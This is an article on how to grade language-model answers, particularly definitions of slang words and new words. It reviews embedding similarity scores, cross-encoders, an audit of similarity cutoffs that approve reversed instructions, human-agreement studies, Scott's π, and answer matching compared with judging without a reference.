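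A single similarity score doesn't show how two texts differ. With an ordinary embedding, a score of 0.7 could reflect a missing detail, a different style or a reversed meaning. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, tried to fix this by retraining an SBERT network so that parts of its embedding stand for particular aspects of meaning. They reserved 16 of the 384 numbers for each of 15 aspects, such as negation, quantity and who did what to whom, and left 144 for everything else. Software can then compare the negation parts of two embeddings separately.

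### Reading both texts together

A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, without producing an embedding for either. Because it processes the texts together, it can compare "withhold" in one directly with "administer" in the other. An SBERT network compresses each text into an embedding before comparing them. The Sentence Transformers documentation describes cross-encoders as more accurate for scoring pairs.

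Reimers and Gurevych developed SBERT for speed. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder about 50 million runs, which they estimated would take 65 hours. SBERT embeds each sentence once and needs about five seconds. But grading answers doesn't require comparing every possible pair. Scoring 500 definitions, each against its own reference, takes a cross-encoder 500 runs, so speed is a weak reason for grading with SBERT.

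Reading the texts together helped most in a task that resembles grading. Reimers and Gurevych compared SBERT with a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together, on arguments from social media. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. On topics missing from the training data, SBERT's agreement with human ratings was about seven points lower than the cross-encoder's. On an ordinary similarity benchmark, the difference was at most about three points. But a cross-encoder trained on ratings of general similarity will only be better at measuring general similarity.

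### Why a mean similarity is not an accuracy

A mean similarity of 0.52 isn't enough to work out how many answers are right. A set split evenly between scores of 0.80 and 0.24 has the same mean as a set in which every answer scores 0.52, but a grader that accepted everything above 0.7 would pass half of the first set and none of the second.

Blind guessing scores 25% on any four-option test, but the cosine similarity of two unrelated texts also depends on the encoder. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared ten encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0 and 0.2, most encoders gave values between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 encoders gave values between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.52 from an E5 encoder would therefore be low even for unrelated sentences. The same score from all-MiniLM-L6-v2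 would be well above the 0.10 and 0.14 in the stadium example.

Cao found that the encoders' scores rose with the human ratings but did not match them in value, so a score of 0.52 also doesn't mean what it would on the human raters' scale. On that scale, 0.4 means two texts are not equivalent but share some details, and 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important.

Length also affects the score. In the toy calculation, adding a second remark about tone would lower the "cuckoo" answer's score from 0.71 to 0.45 without making the answer any less true. A one-word answer can also lose points when the reference is long. The dictionary's definitions range from one word ("crazy") to twelve (for "crop dust"), so a model that always writes about ten words will probably match some of them better than others for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Style probably has a similar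 effect, since training on invented slang raised Llama's score on real entries.

Two baselines would make such a mean easier to interpret. The first is the score of unrelated definitions, which an evaluator can get by shuffling the references and comparing each answer with the definition of some other word. The second is the score of people. Several people define each word, and the evaluator measures how similar their definitions are to the dictionary's. The model's mean can then be placed between the two:

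position = (model's mean − unrelated mean) / (human mean − unrelated mean)

Suppose unrelated definitions score 0.12 on average. GPT-4o's score of 0.52 is then 83% of the way from unrelated to human if human definitions average 0.60, but only 59% of the way if they average 0.80. These percentages are not shares of correct answers, but they would support quite different conclusions about the model.

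The shuffled baseline could also test whether style explains the gain from fine-tuning Llama on dictionary entries. If fine-tuning raised Llama's mean similarity to the shuffled references about as much as to the right ones, the gain came from sounding like a dictionary. If the shuffled mean stayed the same, the new definitions were closer to the right references specifically.

Wu and Sun already had a second human-written definition for some slang terms, because they had matched dictionary entries with Wiktionary definitions to find out which slang was well established. They counted two definitions as a match if at least half of their content words overlapped. That rule excludes definitions with the same meaning but different wording, so the pairs are unsuitable as a human baseline. New definitions from speakers who hadn't seen the dictionary would be better.

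### Wording against meaning: Frias's audit

Besides averaging similarity scores, many programs use a fixed similarity cutoff to accept or reject a text. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested whether passing such a cutoff depends on a text's meaning or its wording.

The two are hard to separate because reversing an instruction often takes one changed word, while restating it faithfully changes most of the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the test sentences, a typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. If a test contains only these two kinds of pair, a score that measured only shared words would rank every reversal above every restatement.

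Frias therefore varied meaning and overlap independently, giving each original sentence four variants. The sentences in this table are illustrations based on "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness".

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness. | Anyone with a tight chest must not get the medication. |
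| Opposite meaning | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness. | Anyone with a tight chest must get the medication. |

The 80 pairs came from 20 originals, ten for each of two tasks. One task was about whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other about whether a rule had survived rewriting. Frias matched the overlap without running any encoder, then tested nine encoder configurations.

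The results use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a cutoff score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 1 means the same-meaning pair always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always scores lower.

Comparing only high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the other five. On that evidence, embeddings would seem to score a sentence with the reversed meaning as more similar than one with the same meaning.

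When overlap was held equal, the results changed, and AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 across the encoders. The best two encoders, bge and mxbai, were also tested directly on reversals against paraphrases, both close to the original in wording. On this comparison, bge scored 0.90 on one task and 0.79 on the other, and mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.82. Ten pairs of each kind give 100 possible comparisons, so 0.90 means that bge got 90 of them in the right order. Some encoders therefore do register a reversal, contrary to the usual account that embeddings can't, but differences in wording affect the score more.

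The study has only ten pairs in each cell, so the 95% confidence interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1. Frias also picked the best two of nine configurations after seeing the results, so they might do less well on new sentences. A language model generated the pairs, all short instructions in a software or clinical style, and one person labelled them.

Even with a good encoder, a program that applies one cutoff to every pair will get many of them wrong. The cutoff that best separated right from wrong differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26.

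The audit included an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the grader counts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its verdicts were weak evidence of whether an answer was right. The pairs were designed to separate wording from meaning, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary tests.

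The same cutoff of 0.8 would also reject many of GPT-4o's slang definitions, although the model picked the right definition almost every time. If none of its own definitions scored below zero, at least 35% of them would fail, because 65% scoring 0.8 would be enough to produce the average of 0.52. A lower cutoff would accept more of these definitions, but also more wrong answers.

Frias found the most striking case in a program already in use. It checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original, and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.9608. The program passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also passed all 56 that changed the meaning, none of which scored below 0.83.

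When "must" became "should", or a quantity or unit changed, the altered sentence nearly always scored higher than the faithful rewrites, with AUROCs between 0 and 0.16. Results for negation were better, with an AUROC of about 0.44, but still close to chance. The tests did not match word overlap, so part of the difference is probably because some kinds of change alter less text than others.

Frias then tried three repairs: switching to mxbai, making the cutoff depend on word overlap, and using a cross-encoder trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. The overlap-based cutoff scored 0.75 on the sentences used to develop the program's tests but 0.53 on sentences from a separate writing session (0.5 is chance). The cross-encoder fell from 0.83 to 0.53. It reads both texts together, but that is evidently not enough by itself. However, the second set had only 40 rewrites, and the interval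 around the cross-encoder's score on it was 0.36 to 0.71, so a useful effect is still possible.

### Negation in newer encoders

Cao's study covers negation in more depth, with many more sentences. Its opening example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a plain negation of that sentence and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated the paraphrase as almost equivalent to the original, at 0.96 out of 1.

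| Encoder | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The encoders usually did better than this example suggests. Over a whole test set of close paraphrases, the eight newer encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average, and mxbai-large did so 84% of the time. Scoring the negation higher in roughly a quarter of cases still makes embedding similarity a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

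A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with opposite words, as when "not bad" replaces "good". The encoder has to pick the one true paraphrase from three candidates, so chance is 33%. Two older encoders from the same "all-" family as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 31% and 35%. The newer encoders averaged 59%. Of three encoders built on large language models, one with 7 billion parameters scored 82%. The other two scored 55% and 59%, no better than much smaller encoders.

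By Frias's reasoning, the simple test can't show how much of the problem comes from missing the negation, because a plain negation, unlike a paraphrase, keeps nearly all of the original's words. Cao's proposed remedy gives better evidence. A cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position in the embedding. Cao calculated which positions, on average, added more to the true paraphrase's score than to the negation's, and gave those positions more weight. With only 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, this raised the newer encoders' average on that test from 59% to 74% without changing the encoders. So the embeddings did contain information about negation, but ordinary cosine similarity barely reflected it.

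### Near misses, and a decision to do without similarity

Some wrong answers are similar to the right one but contain no negation or reversal. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on everyday knowledge across cultures whose organisers rejected similarity scoring for this reason. In its short-answer track, systems answered questions about matters such as food, family and holidays in particular regions. The paper gives the example of "having a croissant for breakfast" against "having cake/bread". An encoder will probably place these answers close together, because all three foods are baked and people eat them in the morning. But they are different answers to a question about what people in a certain place usually eat for breakfast.

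They used exact matching instead, after removing differences such as accents and, in some languages, word endings. This makes the scoring depend heavily on the reference answers. For each region, at least five local people answered the questions, and native speakers listed other names for the same thing, such as "duren" and "buah duren" for durian. They merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" apart from "mango", because a general answer differs from a specific one.

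Ousidhoum and colleagues use the example to justify this choice and report no comparison of the two methods. They acknowledge that exact matching has limitations. A list of names for a food can be reasonably complete, but no list could cover every correct definition of a slang word.

### Wrong answers that score high and right answers that score low

Similarity scores make two kinds of errors. The examples below use two entries from the Online Slang Dictionary and one common idiom. The answers are invented, and the last column gives the likely error rather than a measured score.

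| Expression | Reference | Answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| crop dust | to flatulate while walking through an area or by group of people | to whistle while walking through an area or by group of people | Wrong, scores high |
| once in a blue moon | very rarely | very often | Wrong, scores high |
| crop dust | to flatulate while walking through an area or by group of people | passing gas as you walk past others | Right, scores low |
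| bruddah | alternate spelling of brother | a friendly way to address a close male friend | Right, scores low |

The wrong answer for "crop dust" shares eleven of the reference's twelve words, and the right one shares none. If the wrong answer scores higher, any cutoff low enough to accept the right answer will also accept the wrong one. In an average over many words, scores that are too high for wrong answers can offset scores that are too low for right ones, so a plausible average doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

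How often each kind of error occurs depends on how the wrong answers arise. Frias created reversals by editing the original sentence. A model defining slang isn't given the dictionary's entry in the prompt, so it will rarely produce the same sentence with one word changed. Its wrong answers are more likely to be meanings that fit the example sentence, and their scores will depend on how close their topics are to the real one. Its correct definitions will nearly always be worded differently from the dictionary's. So if a model can define most of the words, as GPT-4o's choices suggest it may, right answers with low scores are probably the more common error.

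## Studies that compare automatic scores with human graders

Controlled sentence pairs show how a similarity score can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong on answers that models produce. To measure that, researchers compare automatic scores with human judgements. The result depends on whether graders are asked if two answers mean the same thing or if an answer is correct, since a score can match human judgements of meaning well but judgements of correctness badly.

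### Similar answers and correct answers

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, labelled pairs of short answers on three levels of similarity. "UV" and "ultraviolet" have the same meaning, "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley" are similar but the second gives less detail, and "power steering" and "air conditioning" are completely dissimilar. Two of the researchers labelled each pair, and a third broke ties.

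Their English pairs came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Several people had answered each question, and each pair consisted of two of their answers to the same question. The researchers chose pairs with different wording, of which 566 shared no words and 376 shared some. A year later, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, removed a few duplicates and reported that 56.7% of the pairs were labelled "completely dissimilar". Yet SQuAD accepts both answers in each pair as correct. If a question asks for a feature of a car, for example, power steering and air conditioning may both be right. A score that matched the human similarity labels perfectly would mark one as wrong whenever the other was the reference.

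Risch and colleagues also used NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Here each pair consisted of a model's answer and the reference answer, and people had already labeled the model's answer as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between each automatic score and the human labels. The bi-encoder embeds the two answers separately, as SBERT does, and the cross-encoder processes them together.

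| Score | SQuAD (similarity): no shared words | Some shared words | NQ-open (correctness): no shared words | Some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

On SQuAD, both networks matched the human labels better than word overlap did. For comparison, the paper gives correlations of 0.61 and 0.68 for the human labellers. On NQ-open, when the answers shared words, the bi-encoder did no better than counting the shared words. When they shared none, its correlation with the labels was 0.23, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in them.

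The labellers were asked a different question, but that probably explains only part of the drop. NQ-open's answers also came from models, about 72% of them were wrong, and many of the hardest cases were names. But Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus point out that two answers can both be correct without being at all similar. For example, the correct answer to "Who won the last FIFA World Cup?" depends on the date and on whether the question is about the men's or the women's tournament.

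They also questioned the cross-encoder's lead. Pearson's r measures how well a straight line fits the data, which is a poor match for labels with only three levels, so they used rank correlations as well. On English pairs with no shared words, the cross-encoder's advantage disappeared (0.36 against 0.37 for the bi-encoder on SQuAD, and 0.20 against 0.21 on NQ-open). It still led on pairs that shared words and on a set of German answers.

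Names caused the most errors on NQ-open. The bi-encoder gave "National Football League" and "the NFL" a similarity of only 0.50, while the cross-encoder gave them 0.90. Numbers also caused trouble, with the cross-encoder scoring "11" and "eleven" at 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in the reverse order. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tried to fix the problem with names by training a new bi-encoder on about 40,000 pairs of names of public figures, but the rank correlation on NQ-open pairs with no shared words rose only from 0.21 to 0.25.

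Another approach is to show the grader the question. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus describe a 2022 study by Bulian and colleagues, who trained a BERT network to predict whether two answers to a SQuAD question are equivalent. The network did better when it also received the question, but adding the passage the question was about did not help further. The question matters because it determines how exact an answer has to be. In an example from Risch and colleagues, the question was how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference answer was "40,000" and the model answered "tens of thousands". People gave this half credit. If the question had been whether the region has more than a thousand plant species, the two answers would have been equally good.

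### Embedding scores on exam answers

The embedding networks in those studies are now old, but newer ones have also done poorly at predicting marks. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, used 992 solutions from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4 transcribed the handwriting in five ways, ranging from a literal copy to a structured description of the student's work. Nine methods then turned each transcript into an embedding. For each pair of solutions to the same problem, the researchers compared the similarity of the embeddings with how close the human graders' marks were.

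The best rank correlation among all the combinations was 0.198, and the best with literal transcripts was 0.142. Even the most similar pairs of solutions differed in marks almost as much as pairs chosen at random. When software grouped the solutions by similarity, the marks within a group typically ranged over about seven points or more, even with the best settings.

This test was harder than comparing an answer with a reference. Two students can each get half marks for different mistakes, so even a perfect measure of meaning would not give a correlation of 1. But solutions with nearly the same meaning should get nearly the same mark, and choosing the solutions with the most similar embeddings was not a reliable way to find such pairs.

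To see what the embeddings did respond to, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, and three wrong versions of each with almost the same wording. One kind of wrong version used Celsius temperatures where the formula needs absolute temperatures. The embeddings reflected wording more than meaning, as in Frias's audit. Each correct statement was generally closest to its own wrong versions, whereas embeddings that reflected the physics would have placed the five correct statements close together. The pattern was clearest after the researchers subtracted the average of all the embeddings.

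### Comparing an answer with wrong candidates too

A similarity of 0.52 means little without knowing what unrelated or wrong answers would score. Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *A-VERT*, deal with this by comparing each answer with a group of right candidates and a group of wrong ones. The software takes the highest score in each group and accepts the answer if

highest score against a right candidate > highest score against a wrong candidate

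Checking whether an answer is more similar to a right candidate than to any wrong one removes the need for a cutoff, which would differ between encoders. An encoder that gives high scores to everything raises both scores. A shared topic also raises both if the wrong candidates are about the same topic as the right ones. Suppose a model defines "crop dust" as "passing gas as you walk past others", and the answer scores 0.45 against the dictionary's definition and 0.30 against the closest wrong candidate. A cutoff of 0.8 would reject this correct answer, but the comparison accepts it.

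Aguirre and colleagues tested the method on 16,380 answers from three open models, using human annotators' verdicts as the standard. The published error rates imply that about 82% of the answers were right, so a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with the annotators about that often. Aguirre and colleagues therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A grader that accepts every answer scores 0.5 on this measure.

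The best embedding model accepted 82% of the right answers and rejected roughly 87% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.847. The best reranker, a model that reads two texts together and rates how relevant one is to the other, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.956. All the embedding models and rerankers had at most 8 billion parameters, so they take little compute to run compared with the large models often used as judges.

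These figures come from favourable conditions. Many of the answers were to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the models saw the options before they answered in their own words. The wrong options served as the wrong candidates. The rest were to simple reasoning puzzles, for which the researchers listed the other names or objects that the puzzle could have used. In both cases, the wrong candidates covered most of the wrong answers a model was likely to give. The researchers also never removed the wrong candidates to see how much they had helped.

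Nobody could list every mistaken definition of a slang word. An evaluator could use three random dictionary entries as the wrong candidates, but the grader would then have the same weakness as Wu and Sun's multiple-choice test. "To whistle while walking through an area" would probably pass as a definition of "crop dust" unless the list happened to include a definition about whistling. Mistakes that other models have made would be better candidates, if people first checked that they were wrong.

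### Scott's π

When a grader gives a verdict of right or wrong, the simplest check is how often the verdict matches a person's. Chandak and colleagues explain why this share can mislead. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts everything will match the human on 70% of the answers. A grader that can assess only 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest will match on about 80%. They therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

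π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = a² + (1 − a)²

P_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and a is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. P_e is how often two graders would agree if each accepted answers at random at that average rate. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the human and an automatic grader each accept 70 of 100 answers and agree on 90. Chance agreement, P_e, is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and π is 0.32/0.42, or 0.76. If the automatic grader instead accepts all 100, observed agreement, P_o, is 0.70 and the average acceptance rate, a, is 0.85. P_e is then 0.745, which makes π about −0.18. The better-known Cohen's κ calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate and would be exactly 0 here. Chandak and colleagues preferred π because, for the same observed agreement, κ rises as the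 two graders' acceptance rates move apart.

π also depends on how many answers are right. If half are right, 98.5% agreement gives a π of 0.97. If 95% are right, the same agreement gives only 0.84, because two graders who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Comparisons of π are therefore safest on the same set of answers.

### Answer matching and judging without a reference

Chandak and colleagues used π to compare answer matching, in which the grader has the reference answer, with judging without a reference.

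They first tested both on hard MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B had answered, and used rule-based software as the standard. The table also includes three ways of using multiple-choice options.

| Method | Agreement with rule-based grading (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as answer matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as answer matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
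| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Probability of each option's text, options not shown | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 was tested both with and without a reference, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.72 comes from having the reference rather than from the grader's general ability. Qwen3-1.7B did better with a reference than DeepSeek-V3 did without one, although DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 400 times as large. A matcher only has to compare the answer with the reference, for example by recognising that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. A judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as answering the question.

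The last three rows compare formats rather than graders, so a low π there can mean that Qwen2.5-7B chose an answer it could not produce.

MATH is an easy case for matching because its answers are numbers and formulas. To test matching on answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers each graded about 800 responses from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The graders could use web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on the four responses to each GPQA-Diamond question.

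On both benchmarks, the two human graders agreed with each other most, and recent answer matchers came close to that level. Large matchers from DeepSeek and Meta agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B was not far behind. Judges without a reference agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed least. More than 80% of the mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges were accepting answers that the human graders had rejected. Switching between three answer matchers did not significantly change the ranking of the tested models.

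High agreement in this study means that the matcher applied the reference as people did, not that the reference was right, because the people also graded by comparing each response with the reference. They followed much the same rules as the matcher, accepting a response only if it covered everything in the reference and any numbers differed by no more than 1%. A judge without the reference had no information about how much detail the answer needed, so some of its apparent mistakes may have come from accepting reasonable answers that were less specific than the reference.

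Chandak and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their results apply only to questions with one correct answer, because they filtered out the rest. They also didn't test whether a model could game the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The matcher's instructions allow additional correct answers, so a model that lists several possibilities might pass if one of them matches. They suggest also reporting a measure that is harder to game, such as multiple choice, because a model that did well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

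Older findings about model graders may no longer hold. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, performed poorly at answer matching, in which a model checks whether a response matches a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues argue that answer matching became good enough for general use only with the recent generation of models.

### From short answers to definitions

Definitions are harder to match than the answers in that study because a correct definition can take many forms. No study described here repeats the π comparison on definitions, but three studies used model graders on new words or idioms and compared their grades with those given by people.

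The task closest to Wu and Sun's comes from Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues (2025), who describe in *NEON* a tool that finds and defines new Polish words. They tested its definitions of 81 words recorded in 2024. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the definitions, and GPT-4o marked each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with a human-written definition. With five example sentences for each word, GPT-4o accepted 71 of Llama's definitions and 78 of DeepSeek-R1's. Without examples, it accepted only 22 and 35, so most of the accepted definitions probably relied on the example sentences.

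Three people then graded the definitions that the models had written with five examples. Like GPT-4o, all three rated DeepSeek-R1 higher than Llama for correctness. One annotator was more lenient than GPT-4o and rejected only two of Llama's definitions and none of DeepSeek-R1's. The other two were stricter, so GPT-4o's totals fell within the range of the annotators' totals. But totals can match even when graders reject different definitions, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than a π calculated from the individual verdicts.

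GPT-4o did less well when it had to choose the better of two definitions, one from a model and one written by a human, shown in random order. It judged them on style and readability as well as correctness. It preferred Llama's definition for 46 words and the human one for 30, with five draws. For DeepSeek-R1, the result was 49 to 23, with nine draws. The three annotators, who didn't know which definitions came from a model, chose the models' definitions less often than GPT-4o did. Two of them also gave Llama more wins than DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-4o gave DeepSeek-R1 more.

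In the Polish study, GPT-4o seems to have preferred model-written definitions in general, perhaps because they were fuller or smoother than the dictionary's. The models that wrote them were from Meta and DeepSeek, so using a grader from a different company, a simple guard against a grader's preference for its own writing, would not have prevented the problem. Asking only whether a definition has the right meaning makes such a preference less likely to affect the score.

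In the second study, *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) collected idioms in six languages and had models write sentences with them or translate sentences that contained them. GPT-4o scored each result from 1 to 3 for how well it conveyed the idiom's meaning, without being given that meaning. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human graders' scores.

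| Task | GPT-4o given the idiom's meaning | Not given the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sentence with the idiom | 0.784 | 0.110 |
| Translating a sentence with the idiom | 0.671 | 0.453 |

When GPT-4o was not given an idiom's meaning, its scores for new sentences were almost unrelated to people's. Its scores for translations suffered less, possibly because the original sentence provided some context. The choice of idioms probably also affected the size of the gap. For these tasks, Kim and colleagues used only Korean and Turkish idioms that the models writing the sentences had repeatedly failed in a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o may have misinterpreted many of these idioms too. In the same test on the full collection, it identified about 72% of the idioms in each language. A newer judge would probably interpret more of them correctly, but any judge may have to score slang that is newer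 than its training data.

People in that study rated sentences and translations, so the correlations don't estimate agreement on graded definitions. They do support the finding on MATH, and they come from a task where the grader has to know what an expression means. A judge that hasn't learned a slang word can tell whether a definition fits the example sentence, but it may accept any meaning that fits.

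The third study, *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses points instead of a single verdict. It tested nine models on Korean words that had appeared in online news since 2020. The models wrote dictionary-style definitions, and Google's Gemini scored them by comparing them with definitions by experts. Lexicographers wrote the scoring criteria, which allow up to 10 points for adequate meaning, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers chose Gemini because it is from a different model family than the tested models, and they had people check a sample of its scores.

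Points allow partial credit for a partly right definition, but a total that includes fluency is hard to interpret, because a fluent definition with the wrong meaning may get some points that a clumsy but correct one loses. Publishing the points for meaning separately would avoid this. If Gemini is biased towards model-written text in general, as GPT-4o seemed to be, its scores for all nine models may also be too high. That would distort the models' ranking less than the apparent quality of their definitions.

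### Partly right definitions and incomplete references

One of the Korean words is "hokangseu", a blend of "hotel" and the French "vacance", which means a staycation at a hotel. Suppose a model defines it as "a holiday". That is partly right, but someone who relied on it would misunderstand the word. A grader that can only accept or reject has to decide whether to accept such definitions, and that decision can change the score considerably. If 60 definitions in 100 are fully right, 25 are partly right and 15 are wrong, the score is 60% under a strict rule, 85% under a lenient one and 72.5% with half credit.

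The rule that works for short answers can also wrongly accept definitions that are too narrow. Chandak and colleagues use a matcher that accepts an answer more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog". This makes sense if the question is which animal someone owns, because anyone who owns a Labrador owns a dog. But "a Labrador" is a bad definition of "dog". Likewise, "a weekend at a luxury hotel in Seoul" contains everything in the definition of "hokangseu" but is too narrow. A grader of definitions needs separate instructions for meanings that are too broad and those that are too narrow.

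Some correct definitions are marked wrong because the reference is incomplete. The dictionary's entry for "bruddah" is only a note on spelling, so a strict matcher would reject "a friendly way to address a close male friend". Adding reference definitions and accepting an answer that matches any of them would help. But many slang words have several senses, so a longer list could make the grader accept a sense that the word doesn't have in the sentence being tested. The grader therefore needs that sentence as well as the references.

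Even with good instructions and references, people will disagree about some definitions. Llama's Polish definitions scored 98% when graded by the most lenient annotator and 88% when graded by GPT-4o. With 200 definitions and a true acceptance rate of 88%, random sampling would produce a standard error of only about 2.3 percentage points. An evaluator checking a similarity score against human judgement may therefore learn more by adding graders than by adding definitions. Reporting each grader's acceptance rate as well as the majority verdict would show how much the score depends on who graded the definitions.
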